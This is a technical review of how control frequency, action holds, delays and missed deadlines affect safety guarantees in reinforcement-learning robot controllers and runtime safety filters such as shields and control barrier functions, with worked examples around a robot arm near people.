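Constrained reinforcement learning assigns a cost to breaking safety rules and limits the total. In the navigation tasks of *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), each step adds one point of cost for every rule the agent breaks, and the expected cost of an episode must not exceed 25. With a single rule, this allows an average of up to 25 violating steps per episode. Another approach limits the probability that a violation begins in any given step.

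The table shows what both limits permit at three frequencies, assuming 50-second episodes for the budget and, for the probability limit, an independent 1 in 100,000 chance that each step starts a violation.

| Control frequency | Violation time allowed per episode | Violation time allowed per hour | Chance of at least one violation per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 2.5 s | 180 s | 30% |
| 20 Hz | 1.25 s | 90 s | 51% |
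| 50 Hz | 0.5 s | 36 s | 83% |

Running a policy at a higher frequency makes the budget stricter but the probability limit looser. For limits set at 20 Hz to mean the same thing at 50 Hz, the engineer has to raise the budget to 62.5 steps and lower the probability limit to 4 in a million. A limit on the share of steps spent in violation can stay the same.

Some methods combine the budget with the discount factor. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts an episode budget d into a per-step limit of d(1 − γ). With d = 25 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.25, or one violation every four steps. If an engineer adjusts γ to 0.996 for 50 Hz but leaves d at 25, the limit falls to 0.1.

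Even a correctly scaled budget can't replace a deadline, because it limits only the average cost per episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average is 10, within the budget of 25. At 20 Hz, a cost of 100 could mean that the arm keeps moving for five seconds with a person beside it.

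### Why learning fails when steps become very short

Shorter steps give the controller more chances to correct itself, so they should never make the best possible policy worse. But they can prevent an agent from finding that policy.

Q-learning estimates Q, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state for one step and then follows its policy. The agent picks the action with the highest Q. Tallec and colleagues prove that the differences in Q between actions vanish as the step shrinks. A step of length δt yields a reward proportional to δt and changes the state, and hence its value, by an amount proportional to δt. Q therefore differs from V, the value of the current state, only by an amount proportional to δt.

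For example, suppose moving the wrong way earns the arm one point per second less than moving the right way. The two actions then differ by 0.05 points over a 50 ms step, but by only 0.001 over a 1 ms step. A network whose estimates are off by 0.01 can still rank the actions at 50 ms, but at 1 ms its errors are ten times the difference, so it can't rank them reliably.

Tallec and colleagues revived a remedy that Leemon Baird proposed in 1994. Their method learns V separately from the advantage, (Q − V)/δt, which doesn't vanish as δt shrinks. It also scales the learning rates with δt and makes random exploration persist over time, because independent random actions cancel out when steps are very short. On simulated tasks such as balancing a pendulum and walking on two legs, the method worked reasonably well at every step length tested, while a standard method's performance varied. The new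 method was still sensitive to step length on Half-Cheetah, a running task.

Policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, have a related problem. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2021) proves that if the outcome remains partly random whatever the agent does, the variance of the basic gradient estimate is at least a constant divided by the step length. Cutting the step to a tenth makes this lower bound ten times as large.

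Later work has moved from short fixed steps to irregular ones. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) tests its method on four simulated movement tasks where very short and very long steps alternate within an episode.

### What an agent gives up by holding actions longer

The simplest way to avoid tiny steps is to repeat each action. In *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues (2020) call the number of steps an agent holds each action the persistence, k. An agent with persistence k faces an ordinary decision problem with longer steps, in which the discount factor is γ^k and each reward is the discounted sum of the rewards during the hold.

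Holding actions longer can lower but never raise the performance of the best possible policy, because the agent has fewer chances to change its action. Metelli and colleagues prove a bound on this loss that grows with how fast the state changes. But longer holds make the effect of each action easier to detect, so an agent with limited data may learn a better policy. The table shows the average returns from their experiments, where higher is better.

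| Task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 169.9 | 176.5 | 239.5 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Lunar Lander | −165.8 | −12.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −44.1 |
| Pendulum | −116.7 | −113.1 | −153.8 | −283.1 | −338.9 |

In CartPole, performance collapses just above the best persistence. With k = 8, the pole falls almost at once. An engineer who tunes the hold for the highest return could therefore have little margin if the real hold is longer. These experiments measured return and had no separate safety constraint.

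How long a policy holds its actions still matters in recent robotics. In *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026), a learned policy makes high-level decisions for a conventional planner. The number of planner steps per decision hardly affected training for hybrid locomotion, which combines wheels and legs, but with legs alone, wrong values often produced a robot that stood still.

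### Ending a hold when the state changes

A policy can also choose how long to hold each action. But if it commits to holding an action for 200 ms and a person enters after 10 ms, it doesn't respond for another 190 ms.

Park and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that is itself a time-bounded obligation. An alarm goes off at a random moment, and the agent receives a large penalty if it presses a switch before the alarm or fails to press it within a time x afterward. An agent that chooses in advance how long to hold each action must keep every hold shorter than x, even though the alarm goes off only once. As x shrinks, the agent must make more decisions, and the variance of its gradient estimate grows without limit.

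Their solution, safe action repetition, makes the length of a hold depend on the state:

1. The policy chooses an action and a radius.
2. The machine repeats the action and measures the state at every short step.
3. A simple program calculates how far the state has moved since the decision.
4. When the distance exceeds the radius, the hold ends and the policy chooses again.

In the toy problem, the alarm changes the state, so the hold ends immediately and the variance stays constant. Park and colleagues also tested the method on eight simulated control tasks with time steps from 0.5 to 50 ms, and its performance was mostly independent of the time step. When they added random pushes or noise to the actions, it beat a version with preset durations on most tasks.

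"Safe" in the method's name refers to the region in which repeating an action still makes sense. The experiments measured reward, and the method doesn't guarantee that the agent obeys a safety rule. The distance in step 3 is the average change across all state variables, after scaling them to comparable sizes. If a person enters and this changes one variable out of 40 by two units, the distance is only 0.05, which may be too little to end the hold. For the robot arm, an engineer could add a condition that ends every hold when someone enters. The method also needs a meaningful distance between states, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure may not work for camera images.

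### Policies that choose their own timing

In *TARC*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025) returned to durations chosen in advance and tested them on real machines. Their policies choose an action and the number of steps to hold it, and training either applies a small penalty for each decision or limits the number of decisions. They compared these policies with ones that decide at every step, on a model car at 30 Hz and a four-legged robot at 50 Hz.

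The legged robot's variable-rate policy made 365 decisions per 1,000 steps and scored slightly better than the policy that decided at every step. It made 16.7 decisions per second while the robot stood still and 50 after a push. In simulation, a policy trained at a fixed 20 Hz, about the same average frequency, had a similar average score but varied much more across training runs. Its average reward ranged from 21.5 to 31.7, compared with 29.7 to 30.6 for the variable-rate policy.

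Sukhija and colleagues point out that if a disturbance arrives during a hold, the policy responds only at its next decision. The higher frequency after a push therefore doesn't shorten the reaction to the push itself. Their experiments used maximum holds of 4, 5 and 10 steps, which are 80, 100 and 200 ms on the legged robot. With no inference delay, these are also the longest reaction times. They also note that their method has no explicit safety constraint.

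The method was also tested in simulation on a vision-language-action model, where the policy chose how much of each action chunk to carry out. It matched the success rate of a fixed 20-action horizon with about 38% fewer calls to the model. The average execution horizon rose to 32 actions, which made the average gap between decisions 60% longer. The success rate on a pick-and-place task can't show whether the longer gap is acceptable when people are nearby.

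The experiments in *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) did include violations. The policy also chooses a command and how long to hold it, but a safety program predicts the state at the end of the hold. If the predicted state exceeds a limit, the program substitutes a conventional backup command and the shortest hold. The experiments simulated a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a drone moving in a vertical plane.

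| | Pendulum | Pole on cart | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hold, learned policy | 397 ms | 308 ms | 281 ms |
| Average hold, classical timing rule | 202 ms | 212 ms | 80 ms |

Haroon and colleagues also trained policies with a penalty for violations instead of the override. On the drone, the best of these policies still had a violation rate of up to 35.4%, compared with zero for the override. On a more complex drone, the penalty also produced zero violations. The override has no violations because the program replaces every action whose predicted result breaks the limit. This doesn't prove that the real machine would stay within the limit, because the prediction uses a linear approximation. The accompanying theorem shows only that the backup command keeps an energy-like quantity from growing, which doesn't by itself keep the pendulum's angle within its limit.

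The paper concludes that long holds are safe because the timing adapts. Its evidence is that a conventional controller with a fixed hold of the same average length was unstable on all three machines. But that controller also used different commands. A fairer test kept the hold fixed and let the policy learn only the commands. On the pendulum, the override then intervened on 80.6% of steps, which supports the conclusion. On the cart, fixed holds did nearly as well as variable ones.

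### Training at one frequency and running at another

Work from 2025 and 2026 takes three approaches to frequency mismatch. One gives the policy the step length as an input. Nhu, Son and Lin (2025), in *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control*, did this for agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. In training, they drew the step length for each episode at random from 1 to 50 ms. The comparison model trained only at 2.5 ms and repeated its actions to fill longer steps.

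On nine simulated manipulation tasks, measured by success and reward, the comparison model got worse as the time steps grew longer, while the time-aware model held up much better. The time-aware model needed no additional training data and still opened a tap in about 90% of attempts at 50 ms. Training only at long steps did not solve the problem, because models trained at a fixed step of 10 ms or more failed at every task they were tested on.

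*ODE Policy* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to output how fast the commanded position should change, instead of the position itself. A program then integrates this speed over the actual time step. A speed of 200 mm/s becomes 10 mm per step at 20 Hz and 2.5 mm at 80 Hz, so the arm follows about the same path in the same time. The paper reports that the trained network supports arbitrary control rates. A higher rate makes the motion finer but doesn't necessarily make the arm react sooner, because the policy uses the same observation for a whole chunk.

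Training can also approach the final frequency gradually. *SATA* (2025) raises both the control frequency and the torque limit of a four-legged robot towards maximum values during training. After about 2,500 of the 3,000 training episodes, the robot has only about 70% of its full capability. Once trained, it runs at the maximum values, which are well outside the range it experienced in training.

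*FreeSpeed* (2026) changes the speed of existing policies without retraining. On four tasks with a real humanoid robot, the average success rate was between 90.0% and 97.5% for commanded speeds from 0.2 to 4 times normal, compared with 93.8% at normal speed. The actual speeds ranged only from 0.38 to 1.97 times normal. These success rates don't measure whether the robot could still stop in time. At 1.97 times its normal speed, an arm needs almost four times its normal braking distance, so the protective separation distance must also increase.

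### Writing the rule in seconds

Engineers can avoid most of these mistakes by stating every limit in physical units and converting it only after they know the control step. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) goes further by constraining the state itself, with decisions at irregular times. Most constraints in reinforcement learning still apply only to the states at decision times, as *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) notes, so they can miss violations between those times.

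If a rule has to count steps, the conversion from time to steps must assume the worst-case step length. For example, jitter can make the steps of a 20 Hz controller vary between 45 and 55 ms.

| Rule | Conversion | Safe limit | With exact 50 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop within 300 ms of an entry | 300/55, rounded down, minus 1 | 4 steps | 5 steps |
| Stay at rest for at least 2 s | 2,000/45, rounded up | 45 steps | 40 steps |
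| Move at no more than 200 mm/s | 200 × 0.045 | 9 mm per step | 10 mm per step |
| At most 1.25 s of violation per episode | 1,250/55, rounded down | 22 steps | 25 steps |

Calculations for deadlines and budgets need to use the longest step duration, while those for minimum durations and speed limits need the shortest. The deadline also allows one fewer step, even with exact timing, because the count starts at the first sample that shows the person, who may have entered almost a full step earlier. Four steps after that sample, at most 275 ms have passed since the person entered, but after five steps it could be 330 ms.

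If the policy chooses how long to hold each action, the cost should be proportional to the duration of the violation. If each decision made during a violation instead adds one point, a one-second violation adds 20 points with 50 ms holds but only 5 with 200 ms holds, so the agent can lower its cost by deciding less often, without shortening the violation.

The longest permitted hold also has to fit within the deadline. The robot arm has to begin braking within 100 ms, so even with no inference delay, no hold may last longer than that. At exactly 50 Hz the limit is five steps, but if steps can take up to 22 ms, it is four. Of the three maximum holds that Sukhija and colleagues tested, the 10-step one would be too long, and the 5-step one would meet the deadline only without jitter.

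## Do runtime safety filters still protect when information arrives late?

If a policy reacts too slowly to stop the arm within 300 ms, a faster safety filter beneath it might stop the arm instead. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) give the usual argument for this arrangement in *VLPSA*. Vision-language-action models produce action chunks less often than the robot needs commands, so a filter that acts only on whole chunks responds slowly when an obstacle enters the workspace. Their filter therefore checks every command. In simulated manipulation tasks, it raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the policy needed no retraining.

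But a filter is subject to delays too. It works from slightly old measurements, it takes time to compute a correction, and the correction takes effect later still. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a safety check can add so much latency that a correct decision comes too late to help.

Two kinds of filter are common. Shields look up the permitted actions in a precomputed strategy. Barrier-function filters solve a small optimisation problem at every control step.

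### Shields and old observations

A shield comes from a safety game, which works like the timed games described earlier but proceeds in equal steps. In each step the environment makes a move, such as a pedestrian walking forward, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if it reaches an unsafe state, and the shield permits every action after which the controller can still avoid losing.

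An ordinary shield needs the current state before every action. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and allows the state to be up to d steps old. The shield uses the last known state and a queue of the d actions the controller has committed to since then to compute the forward set, which contains every state the world may now be in.

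Suppose each step lasts 0.5 seconds and a pedestrian can move up to 1 m per step. The latest information is two steps old and shows a car 30 m from a crossing, moving at 10 m/s, and a pedestrian 3 m from the crossing. If the queue contains two "coast" actions, the car is now 20 m from the crossing. The pedestrian could be anywhere from 1 to 5 m from it.

An action has to be safe in every state in the forward set (the states the system might now be in), and sometimes no such action exists. At a crossroads, a car may need to brake if another car is about to arrive and accelerate if the other car is further off. A driver with current information can tell which case applies, but one with old information may have to allow for both, and neither action is safe in both. A delay-resilient shield has to keep the car out of such situations, so it must intervene earlier.

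The permitted actions now depend on the queue as well as the state, so each step of delay multiplies the size of the game, as it did for the gripper's extended states. The algorithm that Cano Córdoba and colleagues use avoids building this whole game at once:

1. It solves the game without delay and deletes every state from which the controller loses.
2. It solves the remaining game for a delay of one step and again deletes the losing states.
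3. It continues in this way until it reaches the required delay.

Deleting states early is safe because a controller that loses with a short delay also loses with a longer one. In the worst case, the amount of computation still grows like the number of states raised to the power d, but the algorithm is much faster in practice.

When the shield overrides an action, it often has several safe replacements. It can prefer states that stay safe under the longest delay or states that are the most steps away from danger. The two measures can differ widely. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) constructs a game with a state that is a fixed number of steps from danger but tolerates an arbitrarily long delay. A car parked next to a wall is similar, because one wrong action would cause a collision but old information does no harm while the car stays parked. In the 2023 experiments, both preferences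 led to almost the same number of interventions, and the distance to danger took less computation.

### Earlier braking in a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driving program they had made more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approach a crossroads without traffic lights. The game used to compute the shield divides distances into 2 m intervals and speeds into 1 m/s intervals, which gives about 1.1 million states. It overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking to allow for this coarseness.

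Without delay, the shield made the car brake continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it made the car brake earlier because it had to allow for the worst the other car might have done. Newer information usually showed that this hadn't happened, so the shield often switched on and off several times. The car avoided a collision in every case tested.

In the second scenario, with pedestrians at a crossing, the shield also braked earlier as the delay grew. Because of rounding in the model, the game sometimes reached a state in which the shield had no permitted action. The car never broke the safety rule, but the guarantee did not cover those states.

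The table shows how long it took to compute each shield.

| Delay | Two cars | Car and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.5 s) | 13 s | 9 s |
| 2 steps (1 s) | 48 s | 34 s |
| 3 steps (1.5 s) | 167 s | 119 s |

The computation happens once, before the car drives, so these times do not slow the car's reactions. But each additional step of delay multiplies the computation time by about 3.5, and a higher control frequency means more steps for the same delay. With 20 ms steps, a delay of 100 ms is 5 steps and one of 400 ms is 20. If the trend continued, the two-car shield would take about half an hour to compute for 5 steps and thousands of years for 20. Longer steps shorten the computation, but the shield must round every delay up to a whole number of steps. With 0.5-second steps, it treats a delay of 100 ms as 500 ms, so it brakes earlier than necessary.

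### How a barrier function limits speed

A barrier-function filter doesn't need to divide the world into cells. It uses a function h of the machine's state that is non-negative wherever the machine is safe. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, set out the standard condition, which in its simplest form is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The barrier may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. To see why this is enough, multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at or above zero, so the product never falls. Therefore h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), and if h starts positive it stays positive.

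Suppose a gripper is at distance x from a boundary it must not cross and is moving towards it at speed u. With h = x, the barrier changes at the rate −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ αx. For α = 5 per second, the gripper may approach at 1 m/s from 20 cm away and at 0.5 m/s from 10 cm. This value suits the robot arm in the running example, which can brake from 1 m/s to rest in 200 ms, because following the limit never requires harder braking than that.

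The filter searches for the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies the condition. For the gripper, this is the smaller of the policy's speed and 5x. An arm with several joints and obstacles has many such conditions, and the filter handles them together by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear inequalities.

Molnar and colleagues also treat moving hazards. If a person walks towards the gripper at 1.6 m/s, the distance shrinks at u + 1.6 m/s, and the limit falls to 5x − 1.6 m/s. The gripper must therefore stop approaching at 32 cm and back away if the person comes closer. The condition must include the hazard's speed as well as its position, because a filter that uses only position would still allow the gripper to approach at 1 m/s from 20 cm.

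### When the filter holds a command too long

The proof above requires the condition to hold at every moment, but a computer checks it only when it calculates a new command. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, point out that checking only then does not guarantee safety. At 20 cm from the boundary, the filter permits 1 m/s. If the gripper holds that speed for 300 ms, it travels 30 cm and ends 10 cm past the boundary.

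The usual fix adds a margin for everything that could change during the hold. If the gripper's top speed is 1 m/s and a hold lasts T seconds, the distance can shrink by up to T metres before the next check. For the gripper, one of the conditions that Breeden and colleagues prove safe becomes u ≤ 5(x − T), with x in metres.

Another of their conditions is less cautious. It considers how h changes over the hold and adds a margin only for variation in the rate of change. The gripper moves at constant speed during a hold, so it needs no margin, and the limit is u ≤ x/T. This is essentially the condition that Prebet and colleagues proved for their simple car. When the rate varies, the margin is T/2 times the largest possible second derivative of h. Breeden and colleagues prove that this is at most half the general margin.

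The table compares the limits for a gripper 20 cm from the boundary, with its speed capped at 1 m/s. Each cell gives the highest permitted speed and the distance left after the hold.

| Hold | Original condition | General margin | Less cautious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 1.00 m/s, 18 cm | 0.90 m/s, 18.2 cm | 1.00 m/s, 18 cm |
| 100 ms | 1.00 m/s, 10 cm | 0.50 m/s, 15 cm | 1.00 m/s, 10 cm |
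| 300 ms | 1.00 m/s, −10 cm | −0.50 m/s, 35 cm | 0.67 m/s, 0 cm |

With a 300 ms hold, the general margin makes the gripper back away from a position where the other condition lets it keep approaching. Such caution can prevent a machine from doing its job. Breeden and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft reorienting, and their methods completed missions that an earlier, more cautious method failed.

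*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) checks the predicted state at the end of the hold and adds a margin proportional to T to cover the rest of the hold. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) also allows for bounded errors in the measured state used for the prediction. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead allows small violations. It proves that the machine stays within a slightly enlarged safe set if the error from holding commands is small enough, and relies on fast sampling to keep that error small. For a rule about people, the engineer would have to move the boundary outwards by at least the size of that enlargement.

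### When a correction takes effect late

A delay between calculating a command and carrying it out needs a different fix. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, explain that checking the current state is not enough, because the command will act on a later state.

Suppose the filter updates the gripper's speed continuously, but each command takes effect 200 ms late. The gripper approaches at 1 m/s, and the filter starts lowering the speed limit when the gripper is 20 cm from the boundary. The gripper keeps its old speed for another 200 ms and reaches the boundary. It then slows to a stop over the next 200 ms, ending 10 cm past the boundary.

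The standard solution, which also repaired the simple car's proof, is to predict the state at the moment a new command will take effect, using a record of the commands sent but not yet in effect. At 40 cm, the filter calculates that the gripper will be at 20 cm when a new command reaches it, so it starts slowing the gripper at 40 cm. The predicted distance follows the same law as the distance of a gripper without delay, so the original proof applies to it and the gripper never crosses the boundary.

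A filter that compensates for delay by predicting the state needs an accurate estimate of that delay. If the real delay is 250 ms and the filter uses 200 ms, its predicted position is off by 5 cm at 1 m/s. Kiss and colleagues treat such errors as a bounded disturbance and tighten the safety condition, mostly near the boundary, where an error matters most. The guarantee improves as the prediction becomes more accurate.

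A controller's past commands don't help it predict how a person will move. In 200 ms, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 32 cm and may change direction. Molnar and colleagues therefore assume known limits on the errors in the hazard's estimated position and speed, and design the filter for the worst case within those limits. In one of their simulations, a car followed another and measured its position and speed with some error. The ordinary filter violated the safety condition, but the version that accounted for the error limits did not.

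A late filter may also have no solution, because the later it responds, the larger the correction it needs, and that correction may exceed what the motors can deliver. Kiss and colleagues show that a safety condition and a motor limit can each be satisfiable alone but not together. They derive a test for when both can hold and demonstrate their method on simulated cruise control.

Real filters hold each command until the next update and are also subject to delays. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) treats both together. It defines safety using a backup controller that holds its own commands for the same period, so the safe set already reflects the coarser timing.

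### A filter for a whole robot arm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) applies a barrier-function filter to π0.5. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and another encloses the object to avoid. At the start of each episode, one model names this object and a second locates it in the camera images. A small program then tracks its position every five control steps, or 250 ms. The filter checks each command at 20 Hz.

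In simulation, the object either stayed still or moved at 5 cm/s along one of five paths. The table gives averages over these six conditions. A collision means the object shifted by more than 1 mm.

| | Policy alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 65.62% | 27.27% |
| Collision with recorded contact between robot and object | 53.85% | 13.17% |
| Task completed | 62.93% | 61.38% |
| Task completed without collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |

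On a real arm, the robot touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it.

The filter clearly helps, but a 27% collision rate is far from the theorem's guarantee. Agarwal explains that the theorem doesn't apply because it assumes a fixed hazard, exact measurements, and a program that always has a solution and updates its commands continuously. The real system estimates shapes from camera images, holds each command for a control step, and only approximates how the forearm will move. Its condition also omits how far the hazard moves between updates. Agarwal therefore presents the lower collision rate as an experimental result and suggests adding a hold margin, limits on perception errors, and a term for the hazard's speed.

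If the optimisation has no solution, the filter logs this and carries out the policy's original action, so it gives no protection when it can't find a safe command. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an emergency stop instead. Stopping is the better default near a person, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because the arm needs time to brake and the hazard may keep approaching.

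### How old is the hazard estimate?

Park and colleagues built a filter called KNOWS that updates the positions of all tracked objects in every 50 ms control step. They compared it with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start of each episode and never updated it. The table shows each filter's collision rate, averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Obstacle | No filter | Position fixed at start | KNOWS |
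|---|---|---|---|
| Still, close to the target object | 87.6% | 17.8% | 23.6% |
| Still, in the arm's path | 77.0% | 23.9% | 31.3% |
| Moving | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |

When obstacles stayed still, the filter worked better with the fixed position, helped by the simulator's exact data. Once the obstacle moved, the filter using the fixed position prevented hardly any collisions. It still checked every command, but it enforced a distance from the obstacle's old position.

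Agarwal's results show little difference between updating every 50 ms and updating once a second, but the object moved at only 5 cm/s. In the condition where it moved 30 cm away, the collision rate was between 22.8% and 24.8% for every update interval in that range. The rate rose to 28.4% at two seconds and 30.0% at four, close to the 30.3% for an estimate that never changed. The object took a second to move 5 cm, whereas a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers that distance in 31 ms, less than one control step. In a separate test, moving the object 5 cm away from a fixed estimate removed almost three quarters of the filter's benefit.

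Old estimates explain only part of the remaining collisions. Even when Agarwal gave the filter the object's exact shape and motion, the collision rate in the same condition was 18.4%.

### How long does the filter itself take?

The KNOWS filter takes 49.3 ms per step on average, which just fits into its 50 ms control step. Finding the objects in the camera image takes 19.3 ms, calculating their positions in space 9.1 ms, identifying the object the robot is meant to touch 9.4 ms, and solving the optimisation 11.4 ms. Since 49.3 ms is an average, a little jitter can make a step late. Park and colleagues ran the policy on a separate graphics processor. Each policy call takes 243 ms and produces eight actions, or about 30 ms per action, so the policy and the filter would not fit into 50 ms if they had to take turns on one processor.

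Some filters use a neural network to judge safety so that they can handle rules that are hard to express as distances. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) presents a trained filter that accepts instructions such as "avoid the wine bottle". Its fastest version takes about 43 ms, nearly all of it spent processing the images and the instruction. This version replaces any action it judges unsafe with one from a second policy trained only for safety. The version in the main experiments scores up to 200 candidate actions and picks the safe one closest to the original, so that the robot can continue its task. This takes about 220 ms, which is more than four control steps.

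The simulator pauses while the filter computes, so the published results don't reflect this latency. Even with the pause, the robot hit a forbidden object in 46% of runs on a grasping task, compared with 76% without the filter. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge both the latency and the lack of a guarantee. The faster version collided about as often but completed fewer tasks in some settings.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows that much of this latency is avoidable. Its filter scores thousands of candidate actions in about 10 ms because a small network rates each action directly. A version that first predicted each action's result with a larger model could not handle even 50 candidates on the same processor.

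### Checking a whole chunk at once

Correcting commands one at a time can also cause problems, because the policy plans a chunk of actions as one movement and gets no feedback about corrections until its next call. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, independent corrections can add up until the arm no longer follows the plan. A filter might avoid this by checking the whole chunk when it arrives and correcting it as one movement.

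A filter that acts only once per chunk has the same decision gap as the policy. With chunks of ten actions at 20 Hz, it can't respond to anything new for up to 500 ms. In that time a person walks 80 cm, and an arm moving towards them at 1 m/s covers another 50 cm. The filter would need a margin of 1.3 m to allow for both.

Wilkinson and colleagues avoid this trade-off by treating the chunk as a path. A faster control loop follows the path and checks each command against a map of occupied space, which depth cameras keep updated. The arm can leave the path when something is in the way and return to it afterwards. They tested this on a real arm with moving obstacles and people interfering. The guarantee holds only if the map never underestimates an obstacle and the motors follow the commanded speeds closely enough.

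### Could such a filter enforce the 300 ms rule?

The rule requires the arm to begin braking within 100 ms of a person's entry. The table lists the estimated maximum response time for three of these filters, which is the sum of their computation time and the interval between observations. Most of the published times are averages, so the true maximum is higher.

| Filter | Interval between hazard updates | Computation | Longest response |
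|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | 250 ms | 6 ms | 256 ms |
| KNOWS | 50 ms | 49 ms | 99 ms |
| Tabbara and colleagues, fastest version | 50 ms | 43 ms | 93 ms |

KNOWS and the fastest version from Tabbara and colleagues seem to meet the 100 ms limit, but camera and motor delays add to their times. Those delays totaled 66 ms on the robot that Wu and colleagues measured, which would leave 34 ms for the filter's update interval and computation together, less than any of the three filters needs.

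Agarwal's tracker and barrier program together take about 6 ms, so they could run on a new image every 20 ms. But the tracker follows only the object the system chose at the start of the episode. To respond to a person who enters later, the system would first have to run its detector, which takes about 460 ms.

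## What happens when the controller misses some of its deadlines?

Most of the filter times in the previous section are averages, so some cycles take longer. A guarantee requires either an upper limit that no cycle exceeds or a proof that the machine stays safe when some cycles run late. Real-time engineers have methods for both.

### How long can one computation take?

A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take to run, not counting interruptions by other programs. Engineers can estimate it by static analysis, which means calculating an upper limit from the code and a model of the processor. This limit is safe but often far too high. They can also measure many runs and take the longest time, but this may be too low because the slowest possible run may not be among them.

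*Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) explains that run times on modern processors often have a long tail, meaning a few runs take much longer than the rest.

The average and spread of a controller's run times give little information about how often it will miss a deadline. The robot model that Wu and colleagues measured took 61.6 ms on average, with a spread of about 6 ms. If that spread is a standard deviation and the times follow a bell curve, about one run in 900 takes longer than 80 ms. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, up to 9.6% of runs could take that long. A robot that needs a result every 80 ms would get about one late result a minute in the first case, and could get more than one a second in the second.

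### When programs share a processor

A program may also have to wait for others. Its response time runs from the moment it is ready to start until it finishes, including all interruptions. If more urgent programs can interrupt it at any time, the longest response time R satisfies

R = C + Σ ⌈R/Pⱼ⌉ Cⱼ

C is the program's own worst-case execution time. Each more urgent program j runs for up to Cⱼ once every Pⱼ, so it can start up to ⌈R/Pⱼ⌉ times within R, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Since R is on both sides of the equation, the engineer starts with R = C and repeats the calculation until the result stops changing.

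The small controller from the beginning needs 5 ms in every 20 ms cycle. If it shares the processor with two programs that are more urgent, one needing 3 ms every 10 ms and the other 4 ms every 20 ms, the first round gives 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 ms. The 3 ms program can start twice within 12 ms, so the second round gives 5 + 6 + 4 = 15 ms. The third round also gives 15 ms, so the controller always finishes within 15 ms.

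A small error in C can greatly change the controller's longest response time. If the controller needed 10 ms, its longest response time would be 20 ms. If it needed 11 ms, it would be interrupted more times, and its longest response time would rise to 28 ms.

Neural networks on a shared graphics processor often don't fit this formula. *Know the Unknowns*, by Zhu, Li and colleagues, reports that in 2020 common software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch ran networks one after another, without priorities. An urgent network could therefore wait unpredictably long while part of the hardware stood idle. Programs that process camera, radar and lidar data also take longer on some scenes than on others, according to *Statistical Verification of Autonomous System Controllers Under Timing Uncertainties*, by Ghosh, Hobbs and colleagues. The paper describes a wide consensus that safe execution-time limits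 on modern hardware are excessively pessimistic.

Zhu and colleagues also built DART, a system that bounds response times for several networks at once. It measures how long each layer takes, groups the layers into stages and assigns the stages to processors so that scheduling analysis applies. The worst-case response times of urgent networks were up to 98.5% shorter than with existing software. But the bound depends on the measured layer times.

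### Limiting misses instead of forbidding them

A weakly hard constraint lies between a hard deadline and a soft one. It allows misses but limits their pattern. Zhu and colleagues use (m, K) to mean at most m misses in any K consecutive cycles, while Xu and colleagues use it to mean at least m on-time commands in any K cycles. So (1, 3) allows one miss in three cycles under Zhu's definition and two under Xu's. A simpler version limits only the number of consecutive misses.

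The pattern of missed deadlines matters more than the rate. At 50 commands per second, a miss rate of 1% means 30 misses a minute. If they are spread out, each one delays a command by 20 ms. If all 30 come in a row, the machine goes without a new command for 600 ms.

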